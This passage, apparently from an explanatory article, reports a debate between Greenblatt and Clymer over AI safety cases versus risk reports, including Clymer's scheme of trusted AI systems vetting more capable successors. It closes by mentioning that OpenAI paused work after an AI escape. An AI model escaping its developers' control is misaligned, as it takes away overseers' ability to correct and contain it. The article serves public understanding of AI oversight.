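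Greenblatt would prefer developers to publish risk reports, which set out the dangers they have found without having to conclude that the model is safe. The sabotage reports that Anthropic published and METR reviewed are roughly like this. He also wants researchers to look for evidence of danger that would convince outsiders. He worries that some researchers are designing tests that could support a safety case if the result were good, but would change nobody's behaviour if it were bad.

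The two camps overlap, since Clymer also prefers risk reports for now. He thinks safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, which makes them harder to get through American politics. He also thinks most people would do more good by working directly on making models safe than by writing safety cases.

Clymer is more optimistic than most about how strong the argument could eventually become. His proposal starts with an AI system that people have good reason to trust with a limited range of tasks, including developing and checking a slightly more capable successor. That successor does the same for the next system, and so on up to one far more capable than any human. He thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers could be more than 90 per cent confident in the last system. But every step is load-bearing, so confidence falls with each handover, and a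 flaw in the first system's values could pass to all the others. He does not expect companies to be able to give high assurance about such systems for at least five years.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a developer can't make a safety case. If a regulator or the company itself would then stop the work, requiring a safety case could prevent a disaster. If the work would continue anyway, an honest list of the dangers is probably more useful than an unconvincing argument that there are none. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that companies will sometimes stop, but it followed an escape, not a failure to finish a safety case.
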